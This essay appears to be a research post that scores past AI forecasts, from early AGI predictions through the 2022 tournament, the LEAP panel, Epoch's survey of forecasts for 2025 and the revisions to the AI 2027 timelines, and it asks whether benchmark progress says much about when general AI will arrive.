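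These forecasts show that people who know AI well can be wrong by decades, but they are much weaker evidence about whether today's forecasts are wrong. The Archive includes only predictions that failed or are still open, so its success rate would be zero however good forecasters were. Until general AI exists, every forecast of it whose date has passed must have been too early. Someone who predicted in 1965 that it would take until 2300 may have been much further off than Simon, but nobody can score that forecast yet.

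In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not to exist by the end of the twentieth century. The Archive also counts this statement as false, but if he meant a 55% chance, the outcome is only weak evidence against his forecast. More recent forecasts are better evidence of forecasters' accuracy because many include probabilities and concern benchmarks that researchers can check within a few years.

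### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by 2025. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI on three other benchmarks. Across all four, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

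The specialists gave each of the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Those ratios multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for trusting the specialists more if the results were independent. But one cause, that language models improved faster than expected, could explain all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters also don't underestimate every technology. Both groups expected far too much of green technology, and the superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the true amount.

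A smaller contest had already shown the same weakness. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers had corrected themselves by the second year, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

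The experts on the LEAP panel made similar mistakes in 2025. Only 23% of them expected AI to solve FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026. The best model scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it did so in April, though METR's figure for the best public models was lower.

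Todd attributes his low forecasts to two mistakes. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. Early gains tend to multiply, so the same progress that takes a model from 2% to 4% would take it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something closer to 12%.

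The largest error concerned famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' survey expected AI to solve one in about 2054. OpenAI's models solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing this by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict this. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

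A median date alone doesn't show how surprised a forecaster should be. A researcher whose median was 2054 might still have given AI a 10% chance by 2027. According to AIgazine, the LEAP experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. That forecast was too low in hindsight, but one in five events given a 20% chance should happen.

Even forecasters who follow AI closely underestimated its progress in 2026. On 14 January, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain and only half her forecast, but the model succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight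 hours. In early March, Cotra concluded that 24 hours was much too low and raised her guess to over 100.

By September, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about 40 hours, which was already her original 80th percentile for the end of the year. One more doubling by the end of December would bring the horizon to about 80 hours. Her January forecast was therefore much too low, and her March forecast may be slightly too high.

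### Forecasts that were about right

A survey that asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025 is a useful check on these examples, because its organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Its 421 participants were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

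| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
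| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts were roughly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Cotra came third, so a good forecast for one year doesn't guarantee a good one for the next.

The participants were lucky with the timing of their FrontierMath forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on the benchmark. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a post on LessWrong, reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast of the people who answered before the announcement, a year ahead of the date they were forecasting. The people who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. Without that news, the group's forecast for this benchmark would have been far too low.

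### Forecasts that were too fast

*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes one of Musk's earlier forecasts alongside his latest. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026, he predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. This goes further than general AI, which only has to match people. The predicted date is two years later, but the time left until it has hardly changed, from 20 months to 16. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars each time and got no reply.

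Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores both as misses. The predictions look more early than entirely wrong, because AI was writing most of Anthropic's code by late 2025, and Andrej Karpathy says coding agents began to work that December.

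An older forecast, made by Geoffrey Hinton in 2016, is harder to score. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. The ledger counts this as wrong because the number of radiologists in the US rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. But job numbers don't show whether Hinton was right about how well AI would perform, since hospitals could have hired more radiologists even if AI had read every scan better than a doctor. His career advice was bad in either case, because the US now has too few radiologists.

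The table sets the main forecasts side by side.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Error | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad gold level by 2025: superforecasters 2.3%, specialists 8.6% | 2022 | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow | Forecasting Research Institute |
| FrontierMath solved by 2030, according to 23% of LEAP experts | 2025 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow | AIgazine; Todd |
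| 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 | 2025–26 | Reached in April 2026 | Too slow | Todd |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | December 2024 | September 2026 | Too slow | Todd |
| 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | About 40 hours by September | Too slow | Cotra; Faisal |
| FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 40.7% | About right | Epoch AI |
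| SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast | Epoch AI |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Musk) | April 2024 | Not reached | Too fast | Marcus |
| Agents join the workforce in 2025 (Altman) | January 2025 | Little use outside coding | Too fast | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI better than radiologists within five years (Hinton) | 2016 | More radiologists than before | Too fast | AI Forecast Ledger |

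### How late do bold forecasts come true?

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders had been a little too optimistic, while almost everyone else had expected progress to be slower than it was. He found that it would have worked well to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

Todd's rule is less useful for longer forecasts. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years of October 2026, and allowing up to three times as long gives a range of 2028 to 2035. Musk first gave AI 20 months. The rule extends that to 60, so his forecast could still come true as late as April 2029. Todd also drew the rule from short forecasts, and nobody knows whether a threefold delay is right for a harder goal several years away.

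*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is easier to score because it contains many dated predictions. In August 2026, 16 months after publication, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which equals about 11 to 14 months of progress on its timeline. The scenario reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027. If the pace stayed the same, that would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

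The authors graded their own work, however, and the result depends on their method. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first put the pace at about 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For the August estimate, they dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of those was a clear miss, since the scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified and the best model reached 74.5%. Leaving it out may explain part of the apparent improvement since February.

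The scenario was least accurate about how people and governments would react. Its largest numerical error was predicting that the public would become much more concerned about AI. It also describes China merging its AI companies' projects, which has not happened. But it correctly predicted that agents would struggle to gain wide use in 2025, the year Altman expected them to join the workforce.

### A forecast that moved later and then earlier

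The same group's dates for general AI moved back and forth. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, posted in January 2026, records the median forecasts of two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In the table, "AGI" means TED-AI, their milestone for AI at the level of top experts. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The April figures for AGI are approximate, and a dash means the authors' posts give no number in words.

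| Date of forecast | AGI: Kokotajlo | AGI: Lifland | Automated coder: Kokotajlo | Automated coder: Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

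Kokotajlo's median date had moved by two to three years by January. Some newspapers reported the January dates as a retreat from a confident forecast of 2027, but they were comparing a later median with 2027, which was the authors' most likely single year.

The authors gave reasons for each change. In July 2025, Lifland moved his date later after correcting errors in their model and learning of METR's experiment in which AI slowed programmers down. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved both dates about 18 months earlier because METR's time horizon was growing faster than the authors had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.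 So perhaps a third of his revision came from a judgement about what the milestone requires, which no measurement could settle.

Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is better than defending the old one. If the forecaster gives a range as well as a date, readers can use the range to judge whether a change is surprisingly large. In August, Lifland gave the automated coder an 80% chance of arriving between June 2027 and October 2070. His median had moved by about two years since January, a small fraction of that range. Kokotajlo's median had also moved by about two years, but his range ran only from January 2027 to April 2030. His January median was near the late end of his August range, which suggests that his ranges are too narrow.

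If a forecaster has already taken all the evidence into account, nobody should be able to predict which way the next revision will go. Kokotajlo moved his date later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, and then earlier three times, including the November forecast that followed METR's study of Anthropic. If each move were equally likely to go either way, seven moves would include at most one reversal about 11% of the time. This is weak evidence that he revises too little each time.

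After these revisions, Kokotajlo's median forecast in April 2026 put AGI a little over three years away, the same as in April 2025, despite a year of rapid progress. He has since shortened that estimate.

Other forecasters moved in the same directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, another LessWrong post, collected people who had given at least two forecasts with similar definitions. Most moved their forecasts later during 2025, with Todd the only exception, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The author had to estimate some of the ranges and judge which definitions were close enough. The forecasters were also all reacting to the same few model releases and METR chart, so their agreement adds little evidence.

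### Test scores and jobs

Most forecasters underestimated AI's test scores, and well-known figures in the industry often overestimated how soon it would change work. These were mostly different people. The survey participants and panels did not generally expect large effects on employment or GDP by now, and Todd notes that they were right. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, slightly below the actual figure of 5.7%.

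Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low. The 421 survey participants, who were unusually optimistic about AI, expected little more than half of what the three companies earned. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Companies bought far more AI than forecasters expected, but the early effects on jobs were smaller than Altman's and Hinton's forecasts implied.

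A date for general AI is a forecast about whole jobs as well as ability, so it differs from the forecasts of test scores, which were mostly too slow. Hinton saw that AI was getting better at reading images and concluded that it would replace radiologists, whose job includes much more. Someone who expects general AI in 2028 because AI has solved the Olympiad and FrontierMath is making a similar inference.

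Forecasters also have no score for general AI that they could extrapolate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first AI Impacts survey, argues that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run technical trends are often regular. The 2022 tournament supports the point about trends, because individual superforecasters and specialists failed to beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend, although the rule benefited from many questions about things that change slowly. Trends are a good guide to general AI if it needs only more of the same progress. But if it needs a new way for models to learn on the job, predicting its date is more like predicting when an unsolved mathematics problem will be solved, and those forecasts were off by decades.

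Accuracy in forecasting test scores does not seem to show who is right about general AI. In the survey about 2025, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Someone can correctly predict fast progress on benchmarks and still think, as Ege Erdil does, that benchmarks are weak evidence of how close AI is to doing people's jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their opinions about long-term risks. The recent record is a good reason to expect AI to pass benchmarks sooner than panels predict, but a much weaker reason to expect general AI sooner.

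### Did the scorers choose fair examples?

The choice of which forecasters to score can make either side of the debate look inaccurate. AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it calls the "loudest" predictions, and by September only one of the five that were settled had come true, a bet by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Loud predictions are usually bolder than average, so this 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

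Sceptics' predictions can be checked in the same way. Luu did this for Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. Luu had earlier found that the predictions of well-known futurists were generally wrong too.

A less obvious bias is that forecasts tend to look too slow when they are scored before all their dates have passed. Suppose experts give each of ten milestones a median date of 2040 and a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. If they are perfectly calibrated, about one will have happened by then. A scorer will find one settled forecast, which looks 14 years too slow, and nine still open. The forecasts of Olympiad gold and of famous mathematics problems became news because AI reached those milestones early. Any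 milestones that AI reaches much later than experts expect will not show up as errors for years.

This bias can't explain everything, because people also underestimated many of the scores AI would reach by fixed dates. The fairest tests are those whose organisers chose the questions and dates in advance, such as the survey about 2025 and Steinhardt's contest. Forecasters in these also tended to expect slower progress than occurred, though this tendency was much weaker in the survey than in Todd's examples.

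Two forecasts of general AI itself can soon be checked. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research's essay on the forecast put at about 6% likely. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%. The result will favour the specialists by nine to one if he does, but otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would tell us almost nothing about which group to trust.
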